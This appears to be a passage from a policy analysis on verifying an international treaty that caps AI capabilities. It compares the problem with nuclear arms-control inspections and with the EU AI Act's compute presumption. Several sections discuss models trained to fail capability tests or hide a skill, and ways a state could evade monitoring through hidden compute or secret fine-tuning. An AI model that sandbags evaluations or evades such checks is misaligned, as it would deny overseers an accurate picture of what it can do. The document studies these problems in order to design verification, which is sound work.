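The alternative is to attribute capability according to physical capacity, using training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) as the equivalent of throw-weight. B would presume that M can do X because M was trained with as much compute as models known to do X. This works even if A has never tested M or has trained it to fail tests. But compute is a much weaker guide to ability than throw-weight is to the number of warheads. A missile with a throw-weight of 840 kg cannot carry ten 200 kg warheads, but a better algorithm can get more ability from the same number of operations.

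START I used both approaches and took the higher number, and an AI treaty could do the same. Suppose the parties agree on a 30-step intrusion exercise and set the ceiling at 18 steps. Models with as much training compute as M typically complete 25 steps. START I's 40 per cent was four-fifths of the usual 50, and the same discount gives a minimum of 20 steps. If M completes 12 steps in its tests, both states treat it as able to complete 20, and A has to rebut the presumption or accept the consequence. If M completes 23, the attributed level is 23. The discount allows for models that are unusually weak for their training compute, but a model able to complete 25 steps could then pass as one that completes 20.

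### The European Union's presumption

The European Union already has a presumption based on compute, though it applies to companies rather than states. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category that includes any model with "high impact capabilities". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text as of 27 July 2026, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

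The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing budgets in advance, the duty can begin before training has finished. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. If the developer fails to demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the argument and the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

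Under the guidelines, the developer bears the burden of evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The guidelines invite benchmark scores, including forecast scores, and recommend details such as the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. The distinction between safeguards and inability would also matter under a capability ceiling, since a filter that blocks requests for X does not make M unable to do X.

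Several procedural details would carry over well to a treaty. Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the developer's duties, so the developer gains nothing by prolonging the argument. If the facts change after the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the developer has to notify it again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. Before a rejection, the developer sees a draft and can respond, and it has access to the file. Access to the file would be harder to grant between states, because B's file on A might reveal B's intelligence sources.

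A failed rebuttal has moderate consequences. The developer may continue to sell the model but must keep assessing and reducing its risks and protect it against theft. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the Commission to share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond with evidence before imposing a fine.

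Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the rebuttals it has received or its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. A model might be missing from the list because its developer's rebuttal succeeded or because the model never reached the threshold. A and B therefore can't learn from the list how strong a successful rebuttal has to be.

### When companies could not rule a capability out

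AI companies have applied a similar presumption to their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse. Its policy required these protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this, but it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it could no longer clearly rule the ability out, as it had for all its earlier models.

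OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The system card (the safety report published with the product) acknowledged that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish, an ability very close to X.

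Anthropic described the difficulty with this approach when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, also in February 2026. Its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic had taken precautions in such cases, but it recognised that its uncertainty gave other companies only a weak reason to act. B would be in a similar position if it tried to persuade other governments to impose sanctions on A because nobody could rule out that M can do X.

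These decisions show that the presumption can work when its consequences are tolerable, since the companies still released their products. They are weaker evidence that it would work in a treaty, because each company set its own threshold, judged its own evidence and could rewrite its policy, whereas A would be accepting a rival's judgment.

Under the earlier calculation, B needs much less evidence of a violation to justify a milder response. If a missed breakout is five times as harmful as wrongly imposing sanctions, B should impose them only when the probability of a violation is above 17 per cent. Suppose that extra safeguards would prevent as much harm as sanctions but do only a tenth as much harm to an honest A. A missed breakout is then 50 times as harmful as wrongly requiring the safeguards, and the threshold falls to 2 per cent. If the safeguards would prevent only half as much harm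 as sanctions, the threshold is about 4 per cent, which is still low enough to justify a precaution on weak evidence.

### Evidence that could rebut the presumption

A's most direct rebuttal would be to let a joint team try, and fail, to train M to do X. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, may bring out a skill that M has learned to hide, even if the team has only a few successful examples to train on. Failure after a serious attempt at fine-tuning is therefore better evidence of inability than failure when M is only prompted.

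In the opening example, B started with a 30 per cent probability that M could do X, and lowered it to 18 per cent after M showed no sign of X on tests that miss the ability half the time. If fine-tuning would then miss the ability one time in ten, a failed attempt to elicit X that way lowers the probability to 2.1 per cent. With a threshold of 2 per cent, the presumption of capability would still hold, but only by a tenth of a percentage point, and that margin depends on a miss rate that nobody has measured.

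The parties would also need to agree on the training budget in advance. With enough examples and computing power, the team might teach M to do X, and A could fairly object that the inspectors had created the violation. But with a very small budget, failure would be only weak evidence that M cannot do X. A limit of, say, 1 per cent of the original training compute would at least prevent an argument afterwards, although a determined state could use more than that in secret.

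A could instead show that M lacks a skill that X requires. Breaking into a network involves a series of steps, such as finding a weakness, getting in, gaining wider permissions and moving to other machines. Inspectors can set up a network in which the first two steps are already complete and ask M to do the third. If M fails 300 times in a row, its success rate at that step is probably below 1 per cent. If every route goes through that step and the set-up gave M the best possible start, its success rate for the whole intrusion can't be higher than its success rate at that step.

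Both conditions are open to dispute. M might find a route that skips the third step, or a cheap software tool or another model might do that step for it. The approach also stops working as models improve. Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that a leading model may pass the easy tests long before anyone can tell whether it has the dangerous ability.

The remaining kind of evidence is a shortage of computing power. If A can account for all its AI chips, it can show that they could not have performed a large enough training run. For instance, 1,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second can perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, which is less than a third of the EU threshold. A model cannot fake this evidence by underperforming on a test. It is also the only one of the three kinds of evidence that is relevant to N, the possible undeclared model.

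But a state can obtain a capable model without training it from scratch. It could steal one, or use distillation, as the US agencies accused the Chinese firms of doing. So a shortage of chips rebuts the claim that A trained a large model from scratch, but not the claim that it has one. The calculation also depends on A having declared all its chips.

The three kinds of evidence can support one another. For a small model far behind the leaders, a compute record and a few missing skills could make a convincing case. But if M is A's most advanced model, A can't argue that M took too little computing power, because M's computing power triggered the presumption. M probably also has most of the simpler skills, so A is left with only the fine-tuning evidence. The rebuttal is therefore easiest for the models that worry B least. If even a failed fine-tuning attempt can't clear M, an honest A has no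 way to meet its burden, a problem that became notorious when Iraq had to prove it had disarmed.

### Objections to the presumption

Any trigger based on size will catch some harmless systems. Training a model to forecast the weather can take enormous computing power without teaching it how to break into networks. To address this, the EU guidelines classify models by what they produce as well as by size. One of their examples is a weather model trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the level at which the Commission generally begins to treat a model as general-purpose. The model falls outside that category because it cannot generate text, speech, images or video. This is much like SALT II's exemption for tanker aircraft, since in both cases the visible difference bears on the ability in question.

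The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has proposed a further filter that would combine capability triggers with safety benchmarks. This may help a regulator decide which models deserve attention, but it is less useful under a capability ceiling, because a model that behaves safely in tests might still have the prohibited capability and use it when its owner wants it to.

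Filters don't help with systems that are both capable and useful, such as a model that A uses to defend its own networks. The best reply to this objection is to keep the consequence of the presumption mild, so that A can continue its defensive work under supervision. The objection would be very serious if A had to delete the model.

Proxies for ability also go out of date. The 40 per cent rule relied on physical facts about missiles that changed slowly. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for X every year, a model that needed 10^25 operations at signing would need only 1.25 × 10^24 three years later, and a trigger still set at 10^25 would miss it. The AI Act requires the Commission to change the Act's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold is still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

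A treaty could include a similar power to revise the threshold, but it might have to lower the threshold rather than raise it. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so as those models improve, a model needs more ability to qualify, and the threshold may need to rise. The treaty's ceiling on X is fixed, so as training becomes more efficient and X requires fewer operations, the threshold has to fall. Each reduction would bring more ordinary systems under the presumption, and A and B would have to agree on it while both had models near the threshold. An automatic yearly reduction, with a vote needed to stop it, would avoid some of that bargaining, but the drafters would have to guess the rate of progress years ahead.

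A state that is presumed to have a capability has less reason not to develop it. Lowenthal saw this risk in the proposals that led to START I. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, or 1,650 in all. But tests had shown that the missile could carry seven, and counting seven for each would have raised the total to 3,850, well over the limit of 2,500 that President Reagan was proposing for all land-based missiles. A country whose missiles are counted as carrying seven warheads has less reason to load only three. START I reduced this incentive by letting each side lower a missile's count by removing warheads, within limits, and by forbidding it to deploy more than the number attributed.

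An AI treaty could preserve the incentive to abstain by imposing heavier consequences for demonstrated ability than for presumed ability. Suppose that safeguards for a model presumed able to do X cost state A 1 unit, and that sanctions cost it a further 20 if state B has seen the model do X. If A builds the forbidden model and has a 30 per cent chance of being caught using it, its expected cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units. If A complies but cannot rebut the presumption, it pays 1. A compliant A would almost never face the sanctions, because B would have to see the model do something it cannot do. Complying saves A an expected 6 units, so a state that expects to gain more than that from the forbidden model will still build it.

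## Accepting declared limits with inspection rights

A treaty can instead presume that A's own account of its models is true until evidence contradicts it. A would then keep M without proving that M cannot do X, and B would gain inspection rights in return.

In the running case, A would begin by declaring its AI chips, data centres, large training runs and models, and stating that none of the models can do X. B's inspectors would check a sample of these entries on dates that A does not choose. B would also search for anything A had left out, using satellite images, electricity records, chip sales and its own intelligence. If B found something odd, such as a warehouse drawing as much power as a small town, it could demand to inspect the site at short notice. The treaty would have to settle who can order or block such a visit. As long as nothing contradicted the declaration, both states would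 treat A as compliant.

B bears the burden of proof under this rule, as it would before an international court, but it can use the inspections to collect evidence.

The statement about X is the least reliable part of the declaration. A knows how many chips it owns, but it may not know whether M can do X, so an honest declaration could turn out to be false. It would be safer to have A declare things it does know, such as the size of each training run, the tests it gave M, how hard it tried to elicit X, and the results. A could also promise to report within a week if M ever did X. B could then punish A for lying about its tests without punishing it for failing to foresee what M could do.

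### Counting warheads under New START

The United States and Russia used a system of this kind for nine years. New START, their 2010 treaty, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

Instead of attributing warheads to each type of missile, as START I had, New START counted the ones actually sitting on each missile. (Bombers were an exception, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Each counted as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage and inspectors would have found nothing to count.)

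Twice a year, each side had to tell the other how many warheads its missiles carried, in total and at each missile and submarine base. It also sent a notice whenever a missile entered or left service, and every missile and bomber had its own identifying mark. To check this information, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections of bases with deployed missiles or bombers. The other eight, "Type Two", covered places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, as well as sites that a country claimed to have stopped using.

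In a Type One visit to a missile base, the host had an hour to stop moving missiles and working on warheads after the inspectors named the base. When the inspectors arrived, the host gave them a written list of how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover each warhead to hide its design, but the inspectors could examine the covers beforehand, and the number of warheads had to remain obvious. The inspectors could also choose a silo that the host had declared empty. If they found a missile in it, they could count its warheads and put the discovery in their report.

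The host had to make a written declaration about every missile at the base before it knew which one the inspectors would open, so even a small number of visits was an effective check.

START I allowed 28 inspections a year, but they had to cover 70 sites, compared with 35 under New START, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* adds that one Type One inspection collected information that had required two inspections under START I. Under New START, the two countries seem to have used almost every inspection they were allowed. At 18 inspections a year each, they would have made 324 in nine years, and the actual total was 328 when inspections stopped.

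### How the inspections ended

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to halt inspections because of COVID-19. On 8 August 2022 the United States gave notice that it intended to resume them. The next day Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The United States replied that the exemption clause was for specific problems at specific sites. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though his government promised to respect the numerical limits. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) records that Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit.

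Without inspections or new data, the United States could not tell whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but concluded that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. This assessment relied on satellites and other intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023) had expected that each side could still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but would become less sure about warheads over time.

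New START had no clause on what the parties should assume if one of them refused inspections. The United States could easily establish that Russia was refusing them, and found it in violation for doing so. It made no finding on whether Russia was within the warhead limit. The United States responded by withholding its own data and, later, its routine notifications.

An AI treaty could fill this gap by putting a time limit on acceptance. A's declaration might count as accurate for 90 days after the last inspection that B requested and completed. If A refused the next one, both states would presume that M can do X. Even a pause in inspections that both sides wanted, as in 2020, would need an end date.

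New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Six days after the treaty expired, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Neither country has any right to check whether the other is doing so. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

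The Federation of American Scientists expects military planners on both sides to rely more on worst-case assumptions. For example, Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, and a cautious American planner will now tend to count them whether or not Russia has deployed them. In effect, this returns to START I's method of attributing warheads, but without the agreed numbers.

### When cheating does not pay

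Inspectors do not have to find every violation. They only have to make cheating a bad bet. Let G be what A gains from a violation that nobody detects, L what it loses if B catches it, and d the probability of being caught, with compliance worth zero. Cheating is then worth (1 − d)G − dL on average, which is negative when

d > G / (G + L).

If the forbidden model is worth 10 units to A and A would lose 40 if caught, inspections deter A as long as they catch more than 20 per cent of violations. Even the weak test from the earlier example, which flags 30 per cent of violators, would be enough. If A would lose only 10, B would need to catch more than half, and the weak test would fail to deter A.

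False alarms raise the bar, because they make compliance less attractive. If B wrongly flags a compliant A with probability a and imposes the same penalty, the condition becomes

d > (G + aL) / (G + L).

If G is 10, L is 40 and the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, B has to catch 28 per cent of violators instead of 20, and the weak test only just meets that requirement.

L is the loss that A actually expects, so a threat that B is unlikely to carry out adds little to it. When Russia stopped admitting inspectors, the direct American response was to stop sending Russia data and notifications. A state that expected nothing worse for breaking an AI ceiling would be hard to deter.

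The odds were fairly favorable to warhead inspectors. Suppose a country has 500 missiles and secretly puts two extra warheads on 25 of them. If inspectors open ten missiles at random, they have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 25. Real inspectors had to choose a base first, and some visits went to bomber bases, so the actual odds would have been different. If those 50 extra warheads are worth 10 units and L is 40, a 40 per cent detection rate is twice what is needed.

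If the country cheats on only five missiles, the chance of detection falls to about 10 per cent. But ten extra warheads are worth much less than 50. If they are worth 2 units, the detection rate needed to deter cheating falls to about 5 per cent, so the country would still expect to lose by cheating.

B does not have this reassurance with AI. A single hidden model that can do X gives A nearly all the benefit of the violation, because A can run as many copies as its chips allow. A small violation is as hard to detect as a few overloaded missiles, but G stays large.

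### What inspection games add

The formula assumes that A faces the same chance of being caught whenever it cheats. In practice A can watch the inspectors and choose when to cheat. Mathematicians have studied this kind of contest, called an *inspection game*, since the early 1960s, when Melvin Dresher of RAND worked out how to spread a few inspections over a larger number of opportunities to cheat.

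In a small version of the problem, B has one inspection a year, which it can use in either half. An inspection always catches cheating that is under way, and G and L are both 10. If B tosses a coin to choose the half, A has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each, so cheating in a half chosen in advance gains A nothing on average. A does better by waiting to see whether the inspectors come in the first half. If they do, A can cheat in the second without risk. If they don't, A knows they will come in the second and complies. Waiting is worth 5 units to A on average.

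B's best plan is to inspect in the first half with a probability of one third. Cheating immediately and waiting are then each worth about 3.3 units to A, so A still benefits from cheating.

New START had a mild form of this problem. Each side could make a second Type One visit to no more than two bases a year. Once it had made both, the other side knew that no other base already visited would get another Type One visit until the next year.

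More inspections would help, but so would evidence that lasts. If inspectors can still find traces of first-half cheating at the end of the year, a single visit on the last day will catch cheating in either half. Overloading a missile leaves no trace once its owner removes the extra warheads, and A could delete a forbidden model in minutes. A log of chip activity that A cannot alter without leaving signs of tampering might therefore be worth more to B than a larger inspection quota.

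A second result is that A will sometimes cheat if B is free to skip inspections. Suppose each inspection costs B 1 unit and catching a violation saves it 20. If A cheats less than 5 per cent of the time, inspecting costs B more than it saves, so B stops, and A then gains by cheating. In equilibrium, A cheats 5 per cent of the time. A heavier penalty does not change that figure, because B responds by inspecting less often. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by announcing its plan and sticking to it. If B commits to inspecting slightly more often than the deterrence condition requires, A does best by complying. An AI treaty might therefore give B the right to inspect and also require B to use it.

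### From a chip count to an upper bound

Compute accounting is the closest AI equivalent to counting warheads. State A declares its chips and keeps a log of the jobs they run. Inspectors re-run a random sample of the logged jobs on computers that both states trust and check whether the results match. Baker and colleagues suggest adding power meters and other sensors, which could expose hidden work if, for example, the declared jobs seem oddly slow or the chips use more electricity than those jobs need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the final step, which is to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

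Suppose A has a million AI chips and the inspectors can account for 97 per cent of their time. That leaves the equivalent of 30,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, then over a year of about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds they could perform

30,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 3.8 × 10^26 operations.

B can now use A's declaration to set a rough upper bound on the training of N, the possible hidden model, even though the declaration does not list N and nobody has shown that N exists.

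The assumed speed fits the H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI training in 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed is about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used in training, and large training runs often reach about 40 per cent of that. Nvidia's next generation is more than twice as fast, which would raise the bound above 8 × 10^26.

Even the lower figure is almost 40 times the EU threshold of 10^25 and close to outside estimates of around 5 × 10^26 for the largest training runs of 2025. According to Baker and colleagues, leading developers were already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. But 30,000 chips can do as much work in a year as 100,000 can in 110 days. A 3 per cent gap in the accounts could therefore hide a model that would have been at or near the frontier in 2025, though developers have probably moved well beyond that scale since.

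To keep hidden training below 10^26 operations, inspectors would have to account for all but about 8,000 (0.8 per cent) of the million chips. For the EU threshold, they could lose track of only 800. A million chips is also a modest number for a leading AI power. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

### Why the bound weakens

The chip count bounds the computing used to train N, but the treaty is about what N can do. Suppose that every model known to do X took at least 10^27 operations to train. A bound of 3.8 × 10^26 would then be good evidence that N cannot do X. But if better algorithms halve the requirement every year, X will need only 2.5 × 10^26 operations after two years, and the same 3 per cent gap will be big enough to train a model that can do it. If A's stock of chips also doubles every year, the bound will stop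 being good evidence within the first year. B could keep up only by shrinking the gap, and each further reduction is harder than the last.

For this reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can indefinitely prevent violations defined by a fixed amount of computing or by specific abilities. They suggest using it to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If the defences needed more time, states could also limit chip production to slow the growth of computing. This is a serious objection to a permanent ceiling on X. A ceiling that holds for only a few years could still be worth having, but the drafters would need to plan how to use that time.

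The calculation also assumes that A trains N from scratch. A could instead take M, which it is allowed to own, and secretly give a copy more training aimed at X. If training M took 5 × 10^26 operations and the extra training takes 1 per cent of that, about 400 hidden chips, or 0.04 per cent of A's stock, could complete it in a year.

Running a finished model can also take very few chips. Suppose A wants to run 700 agents, the number used in the Hugging Face intrusion, each writing 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, and each token takes 10^12 operations. Chips are usually much less efficient at this work than at training, but even at a tenth of the training speed, about 900 would be enough. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they warn that smaller uses of a powerful model could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error.

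Compute accounting is therefore good at ruling out a large secret training project, but poor at ruling out a secret improvement to a model that A already has. Once M is close to the ceiling on X, such an improvement is the main concern.

### Many routes, several layers

A cheat does not have to beat every check. To undeclared jobs and hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues add two more routes. A could lie about what its declared chips were doing, or tell the truth about a use that breaks the rules and hope that nobody notices. A sensible cheat will choose whichever route gives it the best chance, so the value of d in the deterrence condition is roughly the detection rate on the weakest route. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations on three of the routes but only 25 per cent of hidden data centres, d is 25 per cent. (A could also commit a small violation on each route, and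 these might add up to a large one.)

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover every route. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people, and are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. If a whistleblower programme had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden data centre, it would raise the detection rate on that route from 25 to about 62 per cent. It would add little on a route where inspectors already catch 90 per cent of violations.

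Under a capability ceiling, the least guarded route to a violation may be one that needs no secrecy. A declares model M, accurately describes how M was trained, and lets inspectors test it. If their elicitation misses the prohibited ability, A can openly keep a forbidden model.

Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the technical layers until there is much more research and testing. To show how hard chip security is, they cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. If existing AI chips turn out to be too insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty.

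### What an inspection gives away

More access would solve many of these problems, but even an honest A has reasons to refuse it, because transparency can compromise security. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control in general. When any monitoring thorough enough to show compliance would also endanger the inspected state, the two states arm, even if both would prefer a deal.

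New START avoided this problem because inspectors could check the limit by counting the warheads on each missile, which revealed little about how to build or destroy them. Covers hid the warheads' other details. The parties also agreed not to make the coordinates of their sites public.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two factors to explain how this tradeoff varies between technologies. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, since inspectors have to look more closely when the two are hard to tell apart. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces, since closely inspecting a widely used technology exposes more information unrelated to the treaty. Both factors make this tradeoff harder for AI. Attacking and defending a network take much the same skills, and the data centre that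 runs M may also serve banks, hospitals and a defence ministry.

Nor is there an obvious equivalent of counting covered warheads, since handing over M's weights would give B the ability itself.

### Checks that reveal less

Several proposals try to create such an equivalent by giving B an answer without showing it the evidence. One uses *confidential computing*, a feature of some chips. A supplies its model and B supplies its tests, both encrypted. The chip decrypts them only for a program that the two states have read and approved, then issues a signed result. B never sees the weights, and A cannot train M to fail the tests because it never sees them. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. The method's weak point is the chip, which has to resist attacks by a state that may have years to study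 it.

Baker and colleagues also describe *trusted clusters*, which rely less on the security of any single chip. B supplies and guards the computers so that it can trust the results. A controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches everyone who leaves, so that only the agreed answer gets out. A pass or fail answer is one bit, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits, so even thousands of answers would leak only a tiny fraction of the model.

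Other checks do not require inspecting the model. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an outside link that is fast enough to send text and too slow for joint training with other groups. At the speed assumed earlier, such a group could perform only about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and return to check that nobody had changed them, but they would not need to see any code. This would restrict new training runs but not the use of a finished model, which can run within one group.

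For nuclear weapons, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a system with no inspectors, in which states would help each other's satellites count missiles, launchers and bombers. Satellites could also help B find large data centres, but they can't show what is running inside.

The checks that reveal the least generally need the most development. Scher and Thiergart think that one kind of secure monitoring device could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of work. They also stress that states can often use physical access in place of missing technology, for example by sending people to count chips and install cameras. States could start doing that immediately, though they would give up some secrecy.

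Even a perfect trusted cluster would leave B with the problem of elicitation. A fixed set of tests leaks very little about M but is also the kind of examination most likely to miss a hidden ability. Skilled testers do better when they can look at a failure, change the prompt, retrain the model and try again, but this also teaches them how M works. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of having AI agents do this exploratory testing. B's agents could study M for weeks inside a trusted cluster, report one bit and then be erased. A would have to be sure that the agents could not smuggle anything out, and B would have to be sure that A had not tampered with them. If the agents reported that they could not get M to do X, the two states could still disagree about how good the agents were.

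## Tolerating a band of uncertainty around the limit

Even if A and B cannot agree on how good a test is, they may be able to agree on how wrong its results could be and how high a reading must be before anyone acts on it. The treaty would then need a *legal limit*, which the parties promise not to exceed, and a higher *action level*, the reading at which B may begin a formal response. The gap between them allows for *measurement error*, the amount by which a reading may differ from the true value. Many police forces similarly set speed cameras to trigger only a few miles per hour above the limit.

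Readings between the limit and the action level fall in the *uncertainty band*, and B does not treat them as violations. A is still in breach if M's true ability is above the limit, even when the reading is inside the band, but B has agreed not to act on that reading alone.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about a limit of this kind. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. No physical principle required a limit of exactly 150 kilotons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, it became clear in the negotiations that the Americans would accept a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, although some of their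 delegation wanted a higher one.

Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a state that aims for 150 kilotons will sometimes exceed it. The two governments discussed this in 1974 and 1976 and reached an understanding, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Both would make every effort to comply, but one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as a violation. These would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

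According to State Department records from the period, the Americans also planned to adopt a testing policy with measures to make yields above the threshold less likely. The obvious measure is to design for a lower yield. If yields typically differ from the design by about 10 per cent (one standard deviation), a designer has to aim for about 127 kilotons to keep all but one test in twenty within the threshold.

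The understanding covered mistakes by the state setting off the bomb, but not by the state measuring it from thousands of kilometres away. The treaty also set no action level for those measurements.

### False alarms at the limit

*Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* divides the monitoring of underground tests into detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. At 150 kilotons, detection and identification were easy, but yield estimation had been "remarkably contentious". Analysts measured the explosion's seismic magnitude at distant stations and converted it to a yield using a curve based on earlier explosions of known size. In the 1980s they usually put the uncertainty at a factor of two, which we can take to mean that 95 per cent of estimates fall between half and twice the true yield.

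If measurement errors are as likely to be upward as downward, about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will appear to exceed the limit. If the United States had made an accusation after every reading above 150, it would have falsely accused the Soviet Union after about half of its tests at the limit.

To find a better action level, we can treat the logarithm of the reading as normally distributed, with a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.96, or about 0.354. The reading that a 150-kiloton test exceeds only 5 per cent of the time is

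150 × e^(1.645 × 0.354) ≈ 268 kilotons.

This protects a state that tests at the limit, but it also protects some serious violators. A 300-kiloton test, twice the limit, would produce a reading above 268 kilotons only about 62 per cent of the time. A 200-kiloton test would do so about 20 per cent of the time. More accurate measurement helps reduce both false accusations and missed violations.

| 95% of readings fall within a factor of | Action level for 5% false alarms | Chance of catching 200 kilotons | Chance of catching 300 kilotons |
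|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 268 kilotons | 20% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 211 kilotons | 40% | 96% |
| 1.3 | 187 kilotons | 69% | Over 99% |

The 5 per cent figure is only a convention. The cost formula described earlier would give a lower action level if a missed violation were much more harmful than a false accusation.

Counting readings over a year also helps. Suppose a state tests ten times a year, and its rival responds only to three or more readings above 268 kilotons. A state that always tests at 150 kilotons would face a response in about 1 per cent of years. At 200 kilotons it would face one in about a third of years, and at 300 in almost every year. But these figures assume that the errors in the readings are independent, and the dispute of the 1980s was largely about an error that all the readings shared.

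### The finding of "likely violation"

In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit, while conceding that the evidence was ambiguous. His administration repeated the finding in later reports. It considered distant seismic measurements too inaccurate for effective verification and preferred to measure explosions on site, with a method that the *Science* article *Test ban compliance* describes.

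Other scientists thought the main problem was the curve. In 1987 Evernden and Marsh argued that analysts had overestimated Soviet yields and made incorrect claims of cheating because they had mishandled the geology of the test sites. Americans knew most about explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the test site absorbs seismic waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on older and colder rock that transmits them better, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there.

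A small difference in magnitude makes a large difference in yield. Suppose magnitude rises by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in yield, and the Soviet rock adds 0.3. An analyst who ignores the rock will overestimate the yield by a factor of

10^(0.3 / 0.8) ≈ 2.4,

so a 150-kiloton test will typically read as about 356 kilotons. With the same random error as before, an honest state testing at the limit would exceed the action level of 268 about four times in five. Counting would make this worse, because three high readings a year would be almost certain. (Official American estimates did allow for some difference in geology. The argument was about how much.)

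The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Looking at many tests together averages out random errors, but the estimates still depend on using the right curve to convert seismic magnitude to yield. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) tried to improve the estimates for 96 explosions at the Soviet Shagan River site, near Semipalatinsk, by combining the usual magnitude with two other measures of an explosion's size, since errors that affect one measure may not affect the others. Baker found no clear case of a violation of any nuclear test ban.

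The treaty's protocol contained a partial remedy. It required each side to supply geological data and the yields of past explosions at its test sites, which would have let the other side correct its curve. But the two sides were to exchange this data only on ratification, and the United States had not ratified the treaty, partly because of doubts about accuracy. A and B could avoid this problem by exchanging calibration data before their treaty takes effect.

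### The Joint Verification Experiment

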